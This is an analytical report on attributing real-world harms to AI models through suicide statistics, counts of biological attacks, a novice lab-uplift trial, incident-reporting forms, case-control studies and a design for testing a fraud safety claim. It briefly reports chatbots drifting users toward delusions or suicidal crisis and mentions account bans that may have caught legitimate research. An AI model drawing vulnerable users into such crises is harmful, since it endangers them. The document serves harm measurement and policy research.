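With about 49,000 suicides a year in the United States, chance matters far less. The standard deviation of the yearly count is √49,000, or about 221, which gives a 95% range of about ±434 deaths, or 0.9%. If chance were the only problem, an analyst could detect a change of about 1% within a year.

But the suicide rate itself also changes. The national total rose by about 2,200, almost 5%, from 2020 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If chatbots caused or prevented 500 deaths in a year, the effect would be larger than the variation expected from chance but much smaller than that rise.

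| | Biological attacks in three years | US suicides in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1.5 | 49,000 |
| 95% range from chance alone | 0 to 4 | 48,566 to 49,434 |
| Main obstacle to seeing a model's effect | Chance | Other things that change the rate |

More data reduce the uncertainty from chance but do not show how many attacks would have happened without the AI system. Counting biological attacks over more decades would not fully solve the problem, because policing, ideologies and laboratory equipment would also change over that time.

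### What investigators have found about AI

With so few attacks, the details of each case matter more than the total. A useful investigation would establish what the suspect asked a model, what the model answered, whether he acted on the answer and whether he could have found the same information elsewhere. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 rarely establishes all of this.

On 7 November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad after a confidential tip, according to ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025). They accuse him of trying to make ricin for a branch of the Islamic State. An official said he had not completed the process. The claim about AI comes from a consultancy's assessment, WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), which states that the doctor used search engines and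 ChatGPT to research materials and sources but followed detailed instructions from his handler.

*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) treats the Gujarat case as an early example of someone turning to a chatbot in a toxin plot. That seems fair, but the case is weak evidence that the chatbot made a difference. The doctor already had a handler and a search engine, and he was stopped because of a tip. India's National Investigation Agency brought charges in May 2026. Its allegations, as reported in DeshGujarat's *NIA Chargesheets Three in ISIS-Linked Bioterror Conspiracy Busted by Gujarat ATS* (2026), concern handlers, money, weapons and a home laboratory. Neither those allegations nor ThePrint's police sources mention AI. The chat history could still show that ChatGPT solved a problem the handler could not, but nobody has published it.

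An Ohio man pleaded guilty in 2026 to sending threats to public officials. Nearly 50 of his letters contained white powder that he sometimes described as ricin, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hoodline (2026) reports that investigators examined his devices and found he had discussed the threats with a chatbot and asked it what charges, sentences and prison conditions he might face. Under the FBI's rule for complaints, the case could count as AI-related, although none of those questions was about making a poison. Different databases could also record it as one incident, nearly 50 or none.

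Developers' logs are another source. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons, and it banned the accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Such work is hard to judge because research on a new vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. Anthropic told reporters that it had erred on the side of caution, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, so some of the five cases could be legitimate science.

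Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former official who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If he is right, START's database would exclude any resulting attack carried out under a state's direct control. The count that people would check for an effect could then omit attacks by the most capable users of AI.

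### A trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can run experiments without waiting for an attack. Models now beat specialists on some written virology tests, but Anthropic argues that quiz scores are not enough and that evaluations need to involve real people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

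The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

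The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the main outcome was well within what chance could produce. Its 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. With only nine successes in total, the trial has the same weakness as a count of attacks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, and experts and forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

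A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But the group with AI was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which makes a modest benefit more plausible than none.

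Participants often struggled to get correct answers, especially about DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Beginners may not notice when a model is wrong, which could explain why good test scores did not lead to finished work.

The results apply to models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic considers its models from that year well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but does not offer the same assurance about its current models. A repeat of the trial today might give quite different results because the models are stronger and people have had more practice with them.

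### From laboratory tasks to attacks

It is tempting to multiply the historical rate of attacks by 1.42. One way to see what that assumes is to split the rate into parts:

attacks per year = people who try × chance of getting the materials × chance of completing the laboratory work × chance of using the result before anyone stops them

The trial concerns only the third part. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants had no reason to hide. Multiplying by 1.42 is correct only if:

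- real attackers resemble paid beginners in Boston,
- success on separate, simplified tasks carries over to a whole project,
- all attackers use AI, and its safeguards do not get in their way (the models in the trial ran without their safety filters),
- AI does not change how many people try, and
- AI does not change their chances of getting materials or avoiding the police.

Each of these could be wrong in either direction. A chatbot might encourage people who would otherwise have given up, or its developer might notice them and alert the police. The trial's tasks also concerned viruses, but every biological attack in START's database since 2011 used a toxin. For viruses, the analyst would multiply 1.42 by a rate anywhere from almost zero to 0.24 a year.

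At START's average of 0.8 biological attacks a year, a 1.42-fold increase would bring the rate to about 1.1. Even if every assumption held, an analyst would need roughly 50 years of counts to have a good chance of detecting that increase.

The estimate also reflects the combined effect of having models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because participants could switch freely among them. The marginal risk of one model would probably be smaller. To estimate it, a trial would need a third group with every model except that one, and many more participants.

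### Why an absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety

A run of years without attacks provides some evidence, and how much depends on the size of the effect. Assume again that the normal rate is 0.5 attacks a year.

| Effect of the model on the rate | Chance of no attack in three years | How far three quiet years favour "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| None (0.5 a year) | 22% | |
| 10% higher (0.55 a year) | 19% | 1.2 to 1 |
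| Doubled (1 a year) | 5% | 4.5 to 1 |

Three quiet years would be moderate evidence against a doubling and almost none against a 10% rise. They would be even weaker evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year, but the chance of no such attack in three years is 97%. With a harmless model the chance would be 100%, so three quiet years would barely help distinguish the two.

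The past may also be a poor guide to the future. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, writes that fears of such weapons after the September 2001 attacks proved exaggerated, since terrorists only experimented with crude ones. He still expects AI and synthetic biology to make pathogens accessible to educated terrorists. The 2025 trial does not show that this has happened, but it did not test current models or trained people. A plot that began with a stronger model in 2026 might also take years to succeed or become public.

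The absence of attacks may mean that safeguards blocked the dangerous requests, that the police acted on tips, or that hardly anyone tried. Only the last explanation would make it reasonable to expect the same result if the developer removed the safeguards or published the weights.

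## Records and comparisons that would make attribution possible

Many of the gaps between a use of a model and a published statistic are gaps in records that someone could fill. The table lists five proposals for doing so. None would reveal H₀, the harm that would have occurred without the model, but some would allow much better estimates of it.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | Main cost | What an analyst could infer |
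|---|---|---|---|
| A standard question about AI on police, hospital and coroner forms | The agencies that design the forms | Staff time, and intrusion into private conversations | How often people used a given product before a harm |
| Weekly usage by region, age and model | Developers and the companies that host their models | Competitors learn where a product is growing | Harm per user, and whether harm rose where use rose |
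| Reports passed up from API customers | Developers, through their contracts, and the customers | Customers expose their own failures and their users' data | Which versions fail, and in what kind of product |
| Accounts linked to health or crime records | Developers, record holders and probably a legislature | Two very sensitive sets of data come together | Whether users fare worse than similar people |
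| Case-control studies | Researchers, with hospitals or coroners | Interviews or searches of people's devices | Whether past use was more common among the people harmed |

### A standard question on every form

Relatives often can't say whether someone used a chatbot. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A coroner who asked her family about AI might have recorded a "no" that was wrong. A useful form would therefore cover four things:

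- whether the person used an AI product in the previous 30 days (yes, no, unknown or not asked),
- which product, and whether it was the developer's own app,
- the date of last use, and
- how the person filling in the form knows (saw the conversation, heard about it or guessed).

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports include the exact model and system version, and the template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) makes the version a required field. Few relatives or police officers could fill in that field. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also recommends that developers keep a log of changes for each version. If developers published these logs, an analyst could often work out the version from the product and the date.

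Hospitals are a natural place to start keeping these records. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a proposal for reviewing clinical failures that involve AI, includes fields for the tool's verified version, whether it was a consumer product the hospital had not approved, and whether logs exist. *The Parallel Consultation* found no validated question for identifying psychiatric patients who use chatbots on their own, and concludes that researchers cannot accurately measure exposure without standard records. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* suggests that psychiatrists ask about AI use as they already ask about sleep or social media, and treat the answer as context rather than as an independent cause of illness.

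Coroners' existing forms could also include a question about chatbots. Indiana's *Suicide Death Investigation* form for young people, for example, already has boxes for bullying, school problems and the suicide of a friend. The answers could go into the National Violent Death Reporting System, which covered all 50 states in 2022, according to Forsberg, Sheats and colleagues in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*.

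Investigators would have to ask about chatbot use in every case. If they asked only when they suspected AI was involved, the results would have the same problem as the FBI's AI label. Even complete answers would show only how common chatbot use was before a death, which means little without comparable answers from similar people who are alive.

For fraud, the form should keep the scammer's messages, since the victim can rarely name the model but often still has the text.

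### Usage figures and reports from customers

Anthropic already publishes some usage data. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 broke down use of its Claude app across more than 150 countries and every American state. The March 2026 edition drew on one million conversations from a single week in February, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*. A sample like this is good for comparing places but much less useful for following a trend in harm, because its size would be the same even if total use had doubled.

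An analyst would need weekly usage totals by region, age group and model. Hospital data are already good enough to compare with these totals. Singichetti and colleagues explain that about 83% of American emergency departments contribute to a national system that usually receives their data within 24 hours. If teenagers in some states took up model X earlier than teenagers in others, an analyst could check whether visits for suspected suicide attempts rose first in those states. Regional figures would help much less with fraud, which often crosses borders.

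Self-driving cars show how useful such figures are. California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and the miles they drive each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with entries in the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12. It also sorted each month into phases such as "rare" or "rapid expansion", and the two sources were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database includes crashes outside California, but it is still a strong warning against inferring trends from news stories like those in the database. Even with mileage data, the trend was uncertain, because the apparent fall in incidents per mile was well within what chance could produce.

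No one records the use of deepfake tools the way mileage is recorded for cars. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of GitHub stars for eight deepfake tools, which measures popularity among programmers more than use by fraudsters.

If developers object that weekly totals would help competitors, a statistics office could hold the figures in confidence and publish them late or rounded. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to provide data. Any office publishing the figures would also have to merge small groups, because the only three users over 80 in a rural county might be easy to identify.

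Developers also need information from their API customers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer could require each customer to pass on serious complaints with the date, the model version and a code for the end user. If it received 30 complaints about one version from unrelated apps, it would have good reason to suspect the model rather than the apps. To calculate a rate, it would also need customers to report how many people used their products.

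A customer may hesitate to report a death to a supplier that could cut off its access or launch a competing app. Some protection for those who report would help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems in aviation offer limited immunity from enforcement.

### Linking accounts to health records

Linkage would let researchers follow chatbot users without relying on anyone's memory. It could work like this:

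1. The developer turns each account's phone number or e-mail address into a code, using a secret key. Without the key, someone could run through every possible phone number and reverse the codes.
2. It sends the codes to a statistics office with dates, hours of use and model versions, but no conversations.
3. A hospital register does the same with its patients' details.
4. The office matches the two sets, deletes the codes and lets approved researchers analyse the result inside a secure system.

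Linkage could show how many of the psychiatric patients in the Danish study used a chatbot, which the study didn't establish. It could also show who was already ill before opening an account.

The privacy risk is high even if the conversations are left out, because a leak could expose who had attempted suicide and how many hours they had spent with a chatbot. Asking for consent would reduce that concern, but people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Many accounts would also fail to match, because people share them or sign up with a second e-mail address. Researchers would then count some users as non-users, which would usually make any real effect look smaller.

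Linkage is a poor tool for catching fraud, since scammers seldom register under their own names.

### Case-control studies

A case-control study starts from the harm and looks back. Researchers find people who suffered it (the cases) and similar people who did not (the controls), then compare how many in each group had used the product. This suits rare harms because researchers don't have to follow a million users and wait for deaths. The result is an odds ratio:

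odds ratio = (cases who used it / cases who did not) ÷ (controls who used it / controls who did not)

If use made no difference and the groups were truly comparable, the odds ratio would be 1. Choosing comparable controls is the hard part. In the hypothetical country of one million people described earlier, chatbots had no effect on suicide, but severely distressed people were three times as likely to use them. A case-control study there would give these results:

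| Who is compared | Chatbot users among cases | Chatbot users among controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 69 of 145 (48%) | 24% | 2.9 |
| Severely distressed people only | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60% | 1.0 |
| Other people only | 9 of 45 (20%) | 20% | 1.0 |

The first row makes a harmless product look dangerous, and comparing people with similar levels of distress corrects this. But researchers must use a measure of distress from before the person started using the chatbot. If the chatbot itself made people more distressed, matching them on their later distress would hide part of the harm.

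People who survive a suicide attempt are easier to study than people who died because they can answer questions themselves. If 30% of controls use model X, a study would need about 425 survivors and 425 controls to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.5, and about 8,000 of each for an odds ratio of 1.1. The second study would be large, but American hospitals record more than 3,000 suspected attempts a month among 12- to 17-year-olds alone.

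The researchers would have to search for chatbot use equally thoroughly in both groups. If they search the phones of people who died but only interview the controls, they will find more chatbot use among those who died, even if both groups used chatbots equally.

To study one product, researchers could include only people who had sought emotional support from a chatbot, and compare users of model X with users of its rivals. This removes much of the bias that would come from comparing people who turn to chatbots for support with people who don't. It also helps measure marginal risk, since many users of model X would otherwise have used a rival. It would not detect a harm that all the products cause equally.

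### How drug regulators get from suspicion to cause

Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors the effects of drugs on the population alongside observations from individual doctors (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). It can respond with a warning label or by removing a drug from the market.

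The process usually starts with reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Analysts look for a drug with an unusually high share of reports about one harm. If 50 of 1,000 reports about drug A concern liver damage (5%), compared with 200 of 10,000 about all other drugs (2%), the ratio is 2.5. Regulators treat such a ratio only as a signal to investigate, because publicity can produce it without any change in harm. Reviewers then read the cases to see whether the harm followed the dose at a plausible interval and whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug. If suspicion remains, researchers run a study with a comparison group.

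American doctors began using RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in 1998. By July 1999, officials had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, and they recommended suspending the vaccine's use. Researchers led by Trudy Murphy of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then compared 429 infants who had suffered the blockage with 1,763 who had not. In the first group, 74 infants had received the vaccine, and in the second, 226 had, which gives a crude odds ratio of only about 1.4. But for the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the adjusted odds ratio was about 22. The researchers could calculate this because medical records gave the date of every dose.

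With AI, all the conditions that made this possible are weaker.

A record of when and how much each person used a chatbot would help with attribution, but usually nobody outside the developer knows this, and it is unclear what to count as a dose. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A study that recorded only whether someone had ever used a chatbot could therefore miss the effect, as the crude comparison for RotaShield nearly did.

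Attribution requires an identified product. A chatbot can change under the same name, unlike a vaccine, which has a name and batch number on file and a composition that stays the same.

Knowing how many people used a model, and who they were, would help attribute harm to it. Health records provide this information for infant vaccines, but nobody has such records for downloaded models.

For self-harm, better forms and linked accounts could supply much of what attribution requires. The comparison works less well for fraud, because the person using the product tries to hide that use and someone else suffers the harm.

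### What governments have taken up

Stein and colleagues proposed that governments connect data on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. They wanted the results to lead to specific safeguards. The figures they suggest requesting include total use, use by sector and region, declined requests and closed accounts. Among the drawbacks they list is that requiring companies to publish misuse figures could encourage them to detect less misuse.

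Combining usage figures with economic data and surveys is not enough to infer a causal connection, because a confounder could raise both use and harm.

So far, governments have mainly adopted incident reporting. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the EU's Code of Practice also requires developers to monitor their models after release, but the paper lists standard ways of tracing outputs to a model as a topic for further research.

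The OECD has also tried to make reports comparable. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory, and countries can adapt them. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing forms still differ a good deal. The European Commission's form for high-risk systems has fields for the product's identification number and software version. The OECD's focuses more on how people were using the system and on whether it was a direct cause or a contributing factor, which someone reporting a death would rarely be able to say.

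These measures do not join a developer's usage records to health or crime records, which is the link that attribution most needs.

### How a supervisor's choices change later reports

More reporting could also create a new distortion. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, simulated an authority that receives more reports than it can handle. Each month, on average, 25 reports come from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. The authority can process about half the workload. It handles reports in order of arrival, at random, by priority, or by priority with a bonus for variety. Priority depends on how easily someone could run into the problem and how much damage it could do:

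priority = log(1 + accessibility × potential damage)

Across 100 runs of each policy, the average potential damage of the reports processed was 559 under the priority policy and 181 when the authority worked in order of arrival. The authority also processed relatively more expert reports under the priority policy.

Cebrian and colleagues then added feedback. Each group has an incentive to report, which rises when the authority processes more of its reports than it expects and falls when it processes fewer:

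next month's incentive = this month's × [1 + γ × (share processed − share expected)]

The incentive to report stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how fast people react. Under the priority policy, the incentive rose over time for experts and fell for the other groups. Suppose users expect the authority to process half their reports, but it processes a tenth, and γ is 0.25. Their incentive falls by 10% a month and reaches the minimum in the seventh month. If the number of reports follows the incentive, it halves even though users are no safer.

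This warning is plausible, but the simulation does not show that people behave this way, because the researchers built the reaction into the equation. They also assumed that expert reports concern much more damaging problems. They applied the priority rule to more than 150,000 real ChatGPT conversations that software had flagged as toxic, which tested the sorting but not whether ignored users stop reporting.

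An authority could protect its statistics by reserving some capacity for a random sample of reports, whatever their priority, and publishing the share it processes from each group. The sample would show what kinds of harm people were reporting, and analysts could use the published shares to see when reports might have fallen because people were discouraged from making them.

### Testing a developer's claim about fraud

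Suppose a developer plans to release model X and claim in its safety case that the model "does not materially increase fraud". As it stands, almost no result could contradict that claim. Before release, the developer would have to decide the following and deposit the plan with an outside body.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model X accounts for less than 5% of investment and romance scam complaints in the United States in its first year |
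| Outcome | Complaints to the FBI that include the scammer's messages, whether or not they carry the AI label |
| Exposure data | The share of 1,000 randomly chosen complaints whose messages match text that model X wrote |
| Comparison | Scam groups that lost access to the model and groups that had not yet lost it |
| Baseline | The same scammers with rival models still available, and the same search for the developer's older models in the year before release |
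| Result against the claim | An estimate above 5%, with an uncertainty range entirely above 5% |

To measure exposure, the developer searches its own records for the victims' messages and answers only yes or no for each complaint. It could store short coded fragments of its model's outputs instead of whole conversations, but would have to keep them for many months because victims often complain late. Victims would need to agree to share their messages. The outside body should plant test messages that people have shortened, translated and reworded, to find out how many the search misses.

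Suppose the search caught 60% of the test messages and finds 12 matches among the 1,000 complaints. The corrected share is 2%, with an upper limit of about 3.5%. The claim holds for scams whose messages X wrote, even if all of them would have failed without it. The developer doesn't need to estimate H₀ here, because a model cannot have caused more scams than it played a part in. If the search had caught only 30% of the test messages, the upper limit would be 7% and the claim would lack support.

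With more matches, the comparison becomes necessary. Complaints that mention the same cryptocurrency wallet or phone number probably concern the same group. When the developer bans a group's accounts, an analyst can check whether complaints about it fall relative to complaints about groups that the developer catches only later. Then

share of complaints due to model X = share with its messages × lasting fall after losing access

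| Complaints with X's messages | Fall after losing access | Share due to X | Claim of less than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3.5% | Unknown | At most 3.5% | Supported |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | Supported |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | Contradicted |
| 20% | Unknown | 0 to 20% | Undecided |

The second and third rows have the same amount of misuse but lead to opposite conclusions, because most scammers in the second row found a substitute. The fall is hard to measure well. Groups that get caught early may be less skilled, and some will return under a new name. Both effects would make X look less important than it is. A ban also removes the developer's older models, which could make X look more important. The search of the previous year's complaints would show whether X had mostly replaced those older models.

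The developer should also publish a forecast of total complaints, adjusted with a control series. If such forecasts are typically off by 10%, this one could not confirm or refute an effect of 5%. A rise far above the forecast would still be a reason to look for uses of the model that the search had missed.

Even the favourable result, 12 matches, supports a narrower claim than the original. The developer could write: "In the first year, about 2%, and probably no more than 3.5%, of the investment and romance scam complaints that included messages contained some written by model X through services where we keep records. We do not know the figure for other services, or how much the model helped scammers in ways that would not show up in messages, such as choosing victims or building fake websites."

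If the developer had published the model's weights, it could report the effect of other people's copies only as "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues consider even that answer useful, because trying to classify the effect shows which data are missing.
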